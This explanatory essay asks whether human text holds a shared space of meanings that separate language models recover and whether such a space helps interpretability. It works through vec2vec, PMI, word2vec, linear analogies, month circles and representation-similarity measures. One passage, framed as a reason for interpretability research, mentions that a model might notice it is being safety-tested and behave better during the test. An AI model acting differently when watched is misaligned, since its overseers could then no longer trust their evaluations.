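# Does human language have a latent semantic space that language models recover, and does it help us read them?

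## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word comes next. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and pieces with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. Companies and universities train their models separately, often on different texts and with different designs, yet researchers keep finding similar arrangements of meanings in them, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports. One explanation is that human text already carries an arrangement of meanings, a "latent semantic space", and that every model picks up roughly the same one. If so, that space might also help people work out what a model's internal numbers stand for, which can remain unclear even when they can see all of them.

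Evan R. Murphy connected these two ideas on 26 May 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum whose users often discuss AI safety. A week earlier, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had presented vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. The method translates one model's vectors for texts into another model's vectors without any examples of the same text in both. Their main concern was security, since a thief with only a stolen database of vectors could work out a lot about the documents behind it. Murphy asked whether the paper also had big implications for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Murphy thought that a structure common to all language models ought to help a lot, but acknowledged that this might rest on a misunderstanding of what kind of pattern the method translates.

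One reply was much more confident. Its writer took the result as clear proof of a "latent space inherent in human language", and called translation between that space and a model's internal spaces "a significant chunk of the entire interpretability problem", because it would let people see inside the model. The writer also listed several practical uses, but the caveat at the start of the reply is more important. There the writer cautioned that the paper's results concern vectors for whole documents and that someone still had to try the method on the vectors inside language models, though the writer suspected it would work there too.

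Others in the thread were less sure. One objection was that the vector for a whole text probably contains plenty of information unrelated to meaning, such as how often each word occurs, and that a translator could translate fairly well by matching that. Someone also proposed harder tests, such as training models on different human languages to see whether highly metaphorical sentences can still be matched with their counterparts, or training them on two mathematical formulations of quantum mechanics to see whether equivalent theorems match.

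In a parallel thread, *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked what the paper meant for the worry that AI systems think in deeply alien concepts. Someone there asked the user johnswentworth whether the paper was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts. johnswentworth answered that it was only in a technical sense, and that the right attitude in practice was "it's probably irrelevant". This answer reflects a general distrust of published machine learning results and doesn't identify a fault in this one. The worry about word frequencies is more useful because it gives a rival explanation that an experiment could rule out.

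### Four claims in a chain

The confident reply runs several steps together, and they need different kinds of evidence. Written out, they are:

1. Human text carries a shared structure of meanings. This is a claim about language, and it could be true even if nobody had ever built a language model.
2. Language models recover that structure. This adds something about training: separate models end up with the same arrangement, when each could have found a private one that did the job equally well.
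3. Researchers can map a model's internal states onto the structure. This adds access. A model might have learned the structure and still have it so spread out, or so mixed up with other things, that nobody can find a usable map.
4. Such a map would make interpretability tractable. This adds usefulness, since what the map shows has to be enough to answer the questions people actually have about a model.

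Jha and colleagues support the second claim by arguing that meaning is a property of the text, so different models' vectors for the same text should encode the same meaning. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models arrange that meaning in the same way.

Another question is where the structure comes from. In *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that capable models converge on one representation of reality, whether they learn from text or from pictures. On that view, text is one record of the world among others, and the structure belongs to the world that people write about. Someone who only wants to read a model may not care whether the structure comes from language or from the world, but the answer affects whether we can call it "inherent in human language".

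Goodfire, an interpretability company, defends the step to the fourth claim. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* distinguishes a model's ontology, the concepts into which it divides the world, from the algorithms that operate on those concepts. Goodfire expects that understanding the ontology will lead to a far deeper understanding of the algorithms. It may, but we can know that a vector stands for "dog" without knowing what the model does with it. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, is skeptical of simple accounts in general. "You can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations," he told Quanta Magazine.

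The first claim could be true and the fourth false. Suppose that English text carries an arrangement of meanings, with "dog" near "wolf" and far from "molasses", and that some model has learned it perfectly. Suppose the same model has also learned a pattern that no word names. This pattern is an internal quantity that rises in legal disclaimers, airline apologies and the last lines of recipes, because it helps predict all three. A map of human meanings would place the quantity somewhere between "liability", "sorry" and "serve warm", but a reader who knew its exact location would still understand almost nothing about it.

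My invented quantity is a toy, but *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* makes the general argument.

It holds that the concepts machines derive are too complex for existing human languages because they come from trillions of words of text, several kinds of later training and the quirks of each design. On this view, people will have to coin new words for them. If that is right, the shared structure in text could be real and much of a model could still be unreadable.

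### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a word or text. It has far more numbers (768 for most of the models Jha and colleagues used), but the geometry works the same way.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point the same way on a scale from -1 to 1. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, if a tiny model gives "dog" the vector (3, 4), "wolf" (4, 3) and "molasses" (4, -3), each vector has length 5. For "dog" and "wolf" the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 is 0.96, so they point nearly the same way. For "dog" and "molasses" the sum is 12 - 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. Length doesn't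 affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

Suppose a second model has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, with "dog" at (-4, 3), "wolf" at (-3, 4) and "molasses" at (3, 4). "Dog" and "wolf" still score 0.96 in this model, and "dog" and "molasses" still score 0. Across the two models, though, "dog" scores 0 against "dog", and the second model's "molasses" has the same coordinates as the first model's "dog". Comparing raw vectors from different models is therefore uninformative, even if the relations among the points are identical in both. Real models behave much like this. Jha and colleagues got scores of about 0 for the same text in models built on different base networks. A claim about a shared space is therefore about the relations among the points, and about whether someone can find the rotation, or some more complicated transformation,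 that aligns the two sets.

### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a table learned during training, which gives every position in the text a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design, an attention step in each layer brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the existing vector and passes the sum on.

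An activation, or internal state, is the vector at one layer and one position. The embedding table gives the word "bank" the same starting vector in "they sat on the river bank" and "they robbed the savings bank". A few layers later the two activations differ, because attention has brought in information from "river" in one case and "savings" in the other. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

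A model with 32 layers that reads a thousand tokens computes 32,000 activation vectors, even counting only one per layer and position. It isn't obvious that these vectors all share one space in any useful sense. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reduced the internal vectors of GPT-2 and LLaMa models to a few dimensions and plotted them. In the intermediate layers, the outputs of the attention steps separated clearly from those of the MLPs. Reducing the dimensions can distort distances, but the plots suggest that a map for one part of a model may fail in another.

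Interpretability tries to work out what these numbers stand for and how the model uses them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its research on this in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which says that nobody really knows how large language models work internally and gives planning for safe AI as the reason to find out. For example, researchers want to know whether a model has noticed that it is taking a safety test, since it might behave better during one. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's work on this question as a leading example and recommends that researchers judge their methods by testable tasks on today's models. That is a fair standard for the fourth claim too, because even a beautiful map of meanings might not help anyone tell whether a model has noticed the test.

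### Embeddings of whole texts and activations inside a model

The vectors that vec2vec translates come from a different kind of model, a text-embedding model, which takes in a whole text and returns one vector. A search engine, for example, can compare that vector with the vectors of other texts. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build such a model. Developers run text through an already trained language model, collect the vectors for the individual words, and combine them into one, for instance by averaging. Then they train the model further on pairs of related texts, so that the vectors of related texts end up close together and those of unrelated texts far apart.

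The training objective for that last step is worth seeing, because it dictates what "close" means. For a text x, the developers supply one related text (the positive) and a number of unrelated ones (the negatives), and the model tries to make this quantity small:

loss = -log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + the sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over all negatives ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between x and the positive, usually cosine similarity or a similar measure, s⁻ is the similarity between x and a negative, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ at 0.1, a positive at 0.8 and a single negative at 0.3, the fraction is about 0.993 and the loss is under 0.01. If the negative is also at 0.8, the fraction falls to one half and the loss rises to about 0.69. Training therefore adjusts the vectors until the pairs that the developers chose are more similar than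 the other pairs.

Developers choose these pairs, which according to Zhang and colleagues include questions with their answers, titles with the bodies of web pages, posts with their comments, and texts that share a label. A question doesn't mean the same thing as its answer, so closeness in such a space reflects both similar meaning and relevance. Two text-embedding models may agree partly because their developers had similar ideas about which texts belong together.

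A model that predicts the next token isn't trained to place paraphrases close together. Its activations have to carry whatever helps predict the continuation, including a lot that a search engine could ignore, such as whether a bracket is still open, whether the subject of the sentence was plural, or whether the passage is halfway through a rhyme. "I loved the" and "I hated the" express opposite feelings, but much the same nouns can follow either, so their activations may well be close in the later layers.

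The two kinds of vector are still related, because a text embedding often starts out as a pooled set of activations. Some of the information about meaning in the language model must therefore survive in the embedding, which is a decent reason to think the forum's confident reply could turn out right. There are also two reasons to doubt it. Pooling discards the details of what happened at each position, and the extra training rearranges what is left.

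Jha and colleagues tested a narrower claim than the one the forum discussed. They used six text-embedding models and CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text. Six of the seven have between 109 and 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a leading language model. The seventh, a Qwen model with 4 billion, appears in only one pairing. Most of the base networks, such as BERT and T5, were trained to fill in gaps in text rather than to predict the next token.

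Their conjecture, the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, covers only networks with the *same objective* and the same type of data. They propose that such networks converge on a universal latent space even when their training data and designs differ, and that they converge closely enough for someone to learn to translate between their representations without any matched examples. Two next-token predictors would meet the condition, though the paper doesn't test their activations. A text-embedding model and a next-token predictor would not, because their objectives differ, so a map from a language model's activations into the space that vec2vec found would need separate evidence.

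## How word statistics alone produce a space of meanings

The idea that text carries a structure of meanings is much older than language models. Linguists in the 1950s argued that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Researchers now call this the distributional hypothesis. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other elements that occur around it in actual utterances, and proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

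Harris compared the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, apart from a few about the words themselves. "Lawyer" shares some of those sentences but seldom appears in ones about having one's eyes examined. Someone could make this comparison without knowing what an oculist is. Harris suggested that how much two words differ in meaning corresponds roughly to how much the words around them differ.

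The British linguist J.R. Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", a line that textbooks still quote. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread Firth and Harris and found that their theories differ a lot. Harris wanted to describe language purely from the relations among its parts. Firth treated the company of other words as only one kind of meaning, and thought that linguists also had to study the situation in which people speak, including the objects around them. A program that processes only text gets only Harris's kind of context, so if Firth was right, it can recover at most part of what words mean.

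Harris also denied that the structure in text matches meaning one to one. Brunila and LaViolette cite another of his examples: people can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with a Polish person.

### Measuring the company a word keeps

To use the hypothesis, someone has to turn "company" into numbers. The usual way is to slide a window along a text and record each word together with each neighbor inside the window, its context. Raw counts of these pairs are a poor measure of association, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

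PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / ( p(w) × p(c) ) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of word w and context c, p(w) is the share with w as the word, and p(c) is the share with c as the context. Suppose a small text yields 10,000 pairs, and "drink" is the context in 200 of them, or 2%. "Coffee" is the word in 100 pairs, so we would expect it to occur with "drink" about twice by chance. If it occurs with "drink" 20 times, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is 3.3.

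| Word | Pairs with this word | With "drink" | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 100 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 3.3 |
| tea | 90 | 18 | 1.8 | 10 | 3.3 |
| gravel | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | -1 |

"Tea" is rarer than "coffee" and occurs with "drink" less often, yet it gets the same PMI score. One objection in the LessWrong thread was that a translator between embeddings might mostly be matching word frequencies. PMI divides those frequencies out, so any structure left must come from something else. This shows that word statistics contain more than a record of which words are common, though it doesn't settle the objection for the text embeddings that Jha and colleagues used.

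PMI can be misleadingly high for rare words, though. If a word occurs in only one pair, and its context there happens to be "drink", the ratio is 50 and the PMI is 5.6, well above the PMI for "coffee".

### From a table to vectors

A full PMI table has a row for every word and a column for every context. Each row is already a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar rows. But with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, as in one experiment described below, the table has about 36 billion cells. Researchers therefore factorize it, which means they look for a short vector for each word and each context, so that the dot product of the two (the sum of products in the cosine formula) is close to the number in the corresponding cell.

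Suppose, in the small example, that "sip" behaves exactly like "drink" as a context, and that "road" and "truck" reverse the pattern:

| | drink | sip | road | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 3.3 | 3.3 | -1 | -1 |
| tea | 3.3 | 3.3 | -1 | -1 |
| gravel | -1 | -1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce the table. Let "coffee" and "tea" both be (3.3, -1) and "gravel" be (-1, 3.3), and let the contexts "drink" and "sip" both be (1, 0) and "road" and "truck" both be (0, 1). The dot product for "gravel" and "truck" is -1×0 + 3.3×1 = 3.3, which matches the table, as do the other eleven dot products. The result is a small space of meanings, built without supplying any facts about beverages, in which "coffee" and "tea" are at the same point and "coffee" and "gravel" have a cosine similarity of -0.56.

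word2vec, a popular program for making word vectors, seems to work quite differently. It never builds a table. It goes through the text pair by pair and adjusts its vectors until they can distinguish real pairs from fake ones, in which the context is a word drawn at random. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the program factorizes a PMI table anyway.

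Their argument works like this. For every real pair, the program draws k fake ones. If k is 5, "coffee" occurs with "drink" 20 times among the real pairs and about 10 times among the fake ones, which is five times the 2 expected by chance. The best guess is therefore that a coffee-drink pair is real with odds of 20 to 10, or 2. word2vec converts a dot product x into odds of e^x, so training pushes x toward the natural logarithm of 2. For any word and context, the same reasoning gives

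x = PMI(w, c) - log k

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell independently, and in practice they aren't. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. With k at 1, it missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% when each vector had 100 numbers and by 7.4% when each had 1,000. Methods distribute the resulting errors differently, so the same counts can lead to different spaces. word2vec keeps the errors small for frequent pairs, whereas singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard algebraic method, gives every cell the same weight.

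### Why analogies become parallel directions

The best-known property of these spaces is that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", so the arrow from "man" to "king" is roughly parallel to the one from "woman" to "queen".

The PMI table shows why this could happen. Suppose that, relative to how common each word is, "he" occurs four times as often near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as often near "man" as near "woman". The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the PMI with "he" is 2 higher for "king" than for "queen", and 2 higher for "man" than for "woman". Other context words will have other ratios, perhaps about 1 for "walks" and well below 1 for "dress". If the king-to-queen ratio equals the man-to-woman ratio for every context word, then the row for "king" minus the row for "queen" equals the row for "man"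 minus the row for "woman". The arrow from "queen" to "king" is then parallel to the arrow from "woman" to "man".

Real ratios agree only roughly. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions on the co-occurrence statistics for an analogy to be perfectly linear, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the error terms for analogies that aren't. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, found an average error of 17% when they fitted vectors to PMI. The right answer to an analogy usually beats the runner-up by less than this error, so it is a puzzle that analogies don't fail much more often.

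Their explanation is that random errors in individual contexts largely cancel, because each difference between two word vectors has to fit tens of thousands of contexts at once using only a few hundred numbers. By their theorem, the relative error would shrink about fifteenfold with 300 numbers per word and their vocabulary of 68,430 words.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues offer a different explanation in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They describe each word by yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own term to the PMI. Changing "masculine" to "feminine" therefore moves every word by the same vector.

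This model explains several odd facts. Analogies work better with PMI than with the same ratios without the logarithm, because the logarithm turns the attributes' multiplied effects into sums. They also still work after researchers remove every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", because many other words carry information about the same attribute. The attributes of real words are surely not all independent or yes-or-no, but in simulations the analogies persisted even when researchers added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words.

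### A hidden topic that emits words

The argument so far starts with counts and ends with vectors. Arora and colleagues go the other way, and give the clearest statement of what a latent space behind text could be. In their model, a hidden "discourse vector" c represents what the text is about at each moment. It drifts slowly, and at each step it emits a word. Every word w has a fixed vector v_w, and the chance of emitting it is proportional to

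e^(c · v_w)

When c points toward food, "soup" and "spoon" are both likely, so they tend to occur near each other. To get a formula for this, Arora and colleagues average over all the directions in which c might point. With d for the number of dimensions and Z for a constant, they find approximately

log p(w) = |v_w|² / 2d - log Z

log p(w, w′) = |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d - 2 log Z

PMI is the logarithm of the joint probability minus the logarithms of the two separate ones. When we subtract, the squared lengths and the constants cancel, and what is left is

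PMI(w, w′) = (v_w · v_w′) / d

So if text came from such a process, factorizing its PMI table would recover the hidden vectors, at least approximately. Arora and colleagues state the first claim literally when they call these "ground truth" vectors, which the experimenter tries to recover.

Some of the proof's assumptions hold better than others. The proof needs Z to be nearly the same for every topic, which follows if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues tried 1,000 random topic directions with their trained vectors, and Z mostly stayed within 10% of its average. Korchinski and colleagues object that a perfectly even spread would give all the main directions of the PMI table equal weight, whereas the real weights vary widely. *RAND-WALK* also reports uneven weights, with the weakest direction at roughly a tenth of the average. These results rule out a perfectly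 even spread, but they don't invalidate the proof, which can tolerate some unevenness.

The model also ignores word order. After "she", "thinks" is far more likely than "think", and the topic of the text can't explain the difference. Arora and colleagues suspect this is why their vectors got 61% of grammatical analogies right, while one version of word2vec got 68%. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) extends the model to include syntax. Very frequent words such as "the" may not fit the model either, and Arora and colleagues give them less weight in training.

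Another problem is that each word has only one vector, whatever it means in a given sentence. A follow-up, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), treats the vector of a word like "bank" as a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. It also no longer requires the hidden topics to be spread evenly in every direction.

Even if the model fit the word counts perfectly, it might not describe how they arose, since nobody writes by letting a vector drift and drawing words from it. Korchinski and colleagues get the same analogies from a hidden space of a quite different shape, in which words sit at the corners of a many-dimensional cube. If both accounts explain the analogies, we can't use the analogies to determine which hidden space is the real one, or whether there is just one.

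### Months on a circle

Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and the years of history along a curve, and that a linear map can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive all three findings from one property of text, which they call translation symmetry. For months, this means that the strength of association between two of them in the word counts depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August.

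If that is so, the row for February in a table of months is the row for January moved along by one place, and so on around the year. Mathematicians have long known that the main directions of such a table are waves. The best two-number summary of month number m is, up to a constant,

( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

which puts the months in order around a circle, with April a quarter turn from January. Further numbers add waves that repeat two, three or more times a year. In Wikipedia the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, and for that case Karkada and colleagues derive the size of the nth wave:

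a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

Here σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units where a year has length 2. The formula is exact in the limit of many evenly spaced points. With σ at 1, the once-a-year wave is about 1.9 times as large as the twice-a-year wave. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a circle, and adding a third dimension bends it into a shape like a potato chip. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the US states, the strongest directions vary slowly across the map.

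Karkada and colleagues checked this on word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The shapes matched well in both. The Gemma result partly supplies the test on activations that was still missing according to the forum's confident reply, but it covers only a few families of words with an obvious order or location. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects the two settings mathematically by analyzing how concepts emerge during next-token training as principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the training data's statistics.

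The poor fits are informative too. In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" falls off the circle because it is also a verb. It also falls off the circle in Gemma when the prompt is only the word, but with the longer prompt the circle gets rounder from layer to layer. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which fill a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles. Gemma also places 1735, 1835 and 1935 close together because it processes digits separately, and its strongest direction for US states is related to whether the name has two tokens, as "New York" does. Some of the arrangement inside a language model thus comes from how its tokenizer splits text.

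In the most convincing experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that seems to matter most by resetting every month-month cell in the table to the value expected by chance. The counts then no longer showed any connection between, say, June and July. From this altered table, which covered 25,000 words, they made vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a circle in the right order, although the researchers again left "May" out when computing the plot.

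The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. So many words follow the seasons that altering 144 cells hardly changes the main directions of the table. A table with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not work.

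This result is good evidence that the structure belongs to the text as a whole and isn't an accident of a few counts. It also suggests that, at least in this case, the structure comes from the world, since people write about skiing in December because there is snow then.

### In what sense the space is "inherent"

Building a semantic space from co-occurrence counts requires choosing a corpus, a window and a vocabulary for the counting, then a measure of association, a number of dimensions and a factorization method. If the space changed completely with each choice, it would be odd to call it "inherent in human language", as the forum reply did.

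Karkada and colleagues used a window of 16 words on each side, gave nearer words more weight, and report that their results don't depend strongly on either choice. Other choices matter a great deal. Levy and Goldberg made nine sets of word representations from the same Wikipedia text, using three methods with three settings each. On one test of how similar pairs of words are, all nine agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.74. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the share of correct answers ranged from 21% to 63%. Which words are similar seems to depend mostly on the text, while whether grammatical relations show up as usable directions depends heavily on the method.

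The number of dimensions and the choice of corpus also affect the geometry. Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors with fewer dimensions reproduced the map of the United States more accurately, because those with more dimensions also fit noise. Wikipedia's heavy coverage of wars distorts the timeline learned from it, and a corpus mostly about winter would presumably distort the arrangement of the months.

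Even after we fix all of this and have a single PMI table, the table doesn't determine the vectors. In the coffee and gravel example, we can replace every word vector (x, y) with (x + y, y/10), so that "coffee" becomes (2.3, -0.1) and "gravel" becomes (2.3, 0.33). To compensate, we change the context vectors for "drink" and "sip" to (1, -10) and those for "road" and "truck" to (0, 10). The dot product of "coffee" and "drink" is then 2.3 + 1 = 3.3, the same as before, and all the other dot products are unchanged too. The two factorizations therefore fit the text equally well, but the cosine similarity of "coffee" and "gravel" is -0.56 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

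Karkada and colleagues state the general rule that when words and contexts have separate vectors, the table determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. If each word uses the same vector in both roles, the map can only rotate the space. To get definite shapes with separate vectors, they assume a particular random starting point for training, which keeps the word and context vectors in balance. The cosine similarities in such a space therefore depend partly on the text and partly on the training procedure.

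Harris had already argued in 1954 that the structure exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. For him, whether it exists in the speakers was a separate question that needed other evidence. He also expected that several descriptions of one language might be equally adequate, and asked what stays the same in all of them.

The most sensible meaning of "inherent" here seems to be whatever stays the same when the method changes. The seasonal order of the months does, and so does the similarity between the contexts in which words like "coffee" and "tea" appear, but particular coordinates and exact angles don't. The evidence comes almost entirely from English Wikipedia, so it can't show that other languages would give the same patterns.

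Harris saw no harm in having several descriptions, because each can be mapped onto the others. If two exact factorizations of the same table both use the fewest possible dimensions, a linear map converts one exactly into the other. There may be no such map between spaces made from different corpora or with different numbers of dimensions, because one space can contain distinctions that the other lacks.

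## When two representation spaces count as the same

Two exact factorizations of one PMI table can give very different cosine similarities between "coffee" and "gravel", yet a linear map turns either set of vectors into the other. Whether they count as one space or two depends on what they are used for. The claim that language models "converge" can likewise mean anything from identical numbers to a loose resemblance, and evidence for a loose resemblance doesn't support anything stricter.

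### A ladder of sameness

From strict to loose, the main options are:

| Two spaces are the same if they have | What has to match | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| the same coordinates | every number | nothing |
| the same shape up to a rotation | all distances and angles | the direction of the axes |
| the same shape up to a linear map | parallel directions, and so analogies | distances and angles |
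| the same nearest neighbors | which items are closest to each item | how close they are |
| a learned translation between them | the information the translation needs | almost everything else |

These criteria can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest, because agreement up to a linear map and agreement on neighbors don't imply each other. A rotation keeps every item's neighbors, but a linear map may not. For example, (0, 1) is closer to (0, 0) than (2, 0) is. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of four moves (0, 1) to (0, 4), and (2, 0) is then the closer point.

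It is also possible to agree on neighbors and disagree badly on distances. Suppose two models each place four words on a line:

| | dog | wolf | tea | coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Second model | 0 | 4 | 50 | 51 |

In both models the nearest word to "dog" is "wolf" and the nearest to "coffee" is "tea". The full rankings from each starting word also agree. From "tea", the order is "coffee", "wolf", "dog" in both. But "tea" and "coffee" are twice as far apart as "dog" and "wolf" in the first model, and only a quarter as far apart in the second. No rotation or linear map turns one line into the other. Either model could be used to find the word closest to "tea", but the two give contradictory answers about whether "tea" and "coffee" are more alike than "dog" and "wolf".

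A translation between two representation spaces is informative only if it also works on items it wasn't fitted to, because a lookup table can translate any finite list of distinct vectors into any other list. The translation is more informative if the function is simple.

### Fitting a rotation to paired points

If researchers have paired data, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the best rotation from one space to the other. They put the first model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the second model's vectors for the same texts, in the same order, in the rows of Y. They then want the rotation Q that makes the total squared distance between X and YQ as small as possible. The solution takes two steps:

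XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

Q = VUᵀ

The first step is a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix XᵀY into a rotation, a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation. The second step drops the stretch and combines the two rotations in reverse.

We can try this on the earlier example, in which one model had "dog" at (3, 4), "wolf" at (4, 3) and "molasses" at (4, -3), and the other had them at (-4, 3), (-3, 4) and (3, 4). XᵀY then has the rows (-12, 41) and (-34, 12), and Q has the rows (0, -1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the second model's "dog" by Q gives (3, 4), its position in the first model, and the other two words also match their positions there.

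With real models, some distance remains after the best rotation, and it measures how far the two spaces are from being rotations of each other. Researchers usually subtract each model's average vector first, so that a shift doesn't count as a difference. If they allow any linear map instead of only rotations, the problem becomes ordinary linear regression, which always fits the given pairs at least as well but has more freedom to fit noise. Both methods need the pairs, whereas vec2vec works without them.

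### Which kind of sameness each claim needs

The claim that text carries a shared structure requires the least similarity between spaces. The relations among meanings only have to stay the same when the method or the corpus changes, and agreement on neighbors would show that. The claim that models recover the structure requires the same agreement between models, but in fine detail, because two models that agree only that animals differ from drinks haven't recovered much.

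To map a model's internal states onto the structure, researchers need a translation that works on new text. Agreement on neighbors suggests that one might exist, but researchers still have to find it. A linear map would be far better than an arbitrary function, because researchers can fit it from fewer examples and it can't do much computing of its own. A very flexible function might work out the meaning itself, and then we could learn little from its output about what the model had represented.

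The claim about interpretability also requires a simple translation, and it requires that people understand the space it translates into. Even a perfect match between two spaces doesn't guarantee this, because one can be an exact rotation of the other when people can read neither.

### Measures that skip the map

Researchers often compare two spaces without fitting a map between them. They compute the relations among the items within each space, then compare those relations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes what the common measures ignore.

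Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether the distances between all pairs of items rank in the same order in both spaces. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, compares the dot products of all pairs after subtracting each space's average vector. Its score doesn't change when either space is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Canonical correlation analysis gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either space. Neighborhood agreement is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both spaces, averaged over all items.

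For the four words on a line, neighborhood agreement is a perfect 1, RSA is 0.89 and linear CKA is 0.91. RSA and CKA are high even though the ratio of the animal distance to the drink distance differs eightfold between the two models. This is mostly because both models place the animals far from the drinks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They picture images and text as two projections of the same events, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and expect models to recover more of the events as they improve. Quanta Magazine traces the paper to early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the earlier work had compared only vision models.

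Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a set of standard tasks had more similar representations. They then gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and checked whether a caption's nearest neighbors belonged to the same items as its picture's nearest neighbors. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

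"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to favor simple solutions, which should stop large models from using their extra capacity for needlessly complicated ones. These reasons make it plausible that the options become fewer, but they don't show that the remaining representations share distances between points as well as neighbors, since two spaces that differ by a stretch might work equally well for the same tasks.

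Their mathematical argument is stricter. It assumes a world of separate events in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching captions do, so the PMI table for pictures is the same as the one for captions. Huh and colleagues consider models that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, much as word2vec does. In the best case, the dot products of such a model equal the PMI plus a constant:

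f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

The constant cancels when we compute a distance from dot products, so in this idealized world every distance would be the same in a picture model and a text model. A rotation and a shift would then turn one space into the other.

The similarity that Huh and colleagues measured is much weaker. The highest neighborhood agreement between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, meaning that they shared about 16% of nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also point out that pictures and words don't correspond one-to-one, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and words may never convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. However, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

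### How much similarity comes from chance

Gröger and colleagues asked how high similarity scores would be if two models had nothing in common. For many measures, this baseline depends on the size of the models, which is a serious problem for a hypothesis about how size affects similarity.

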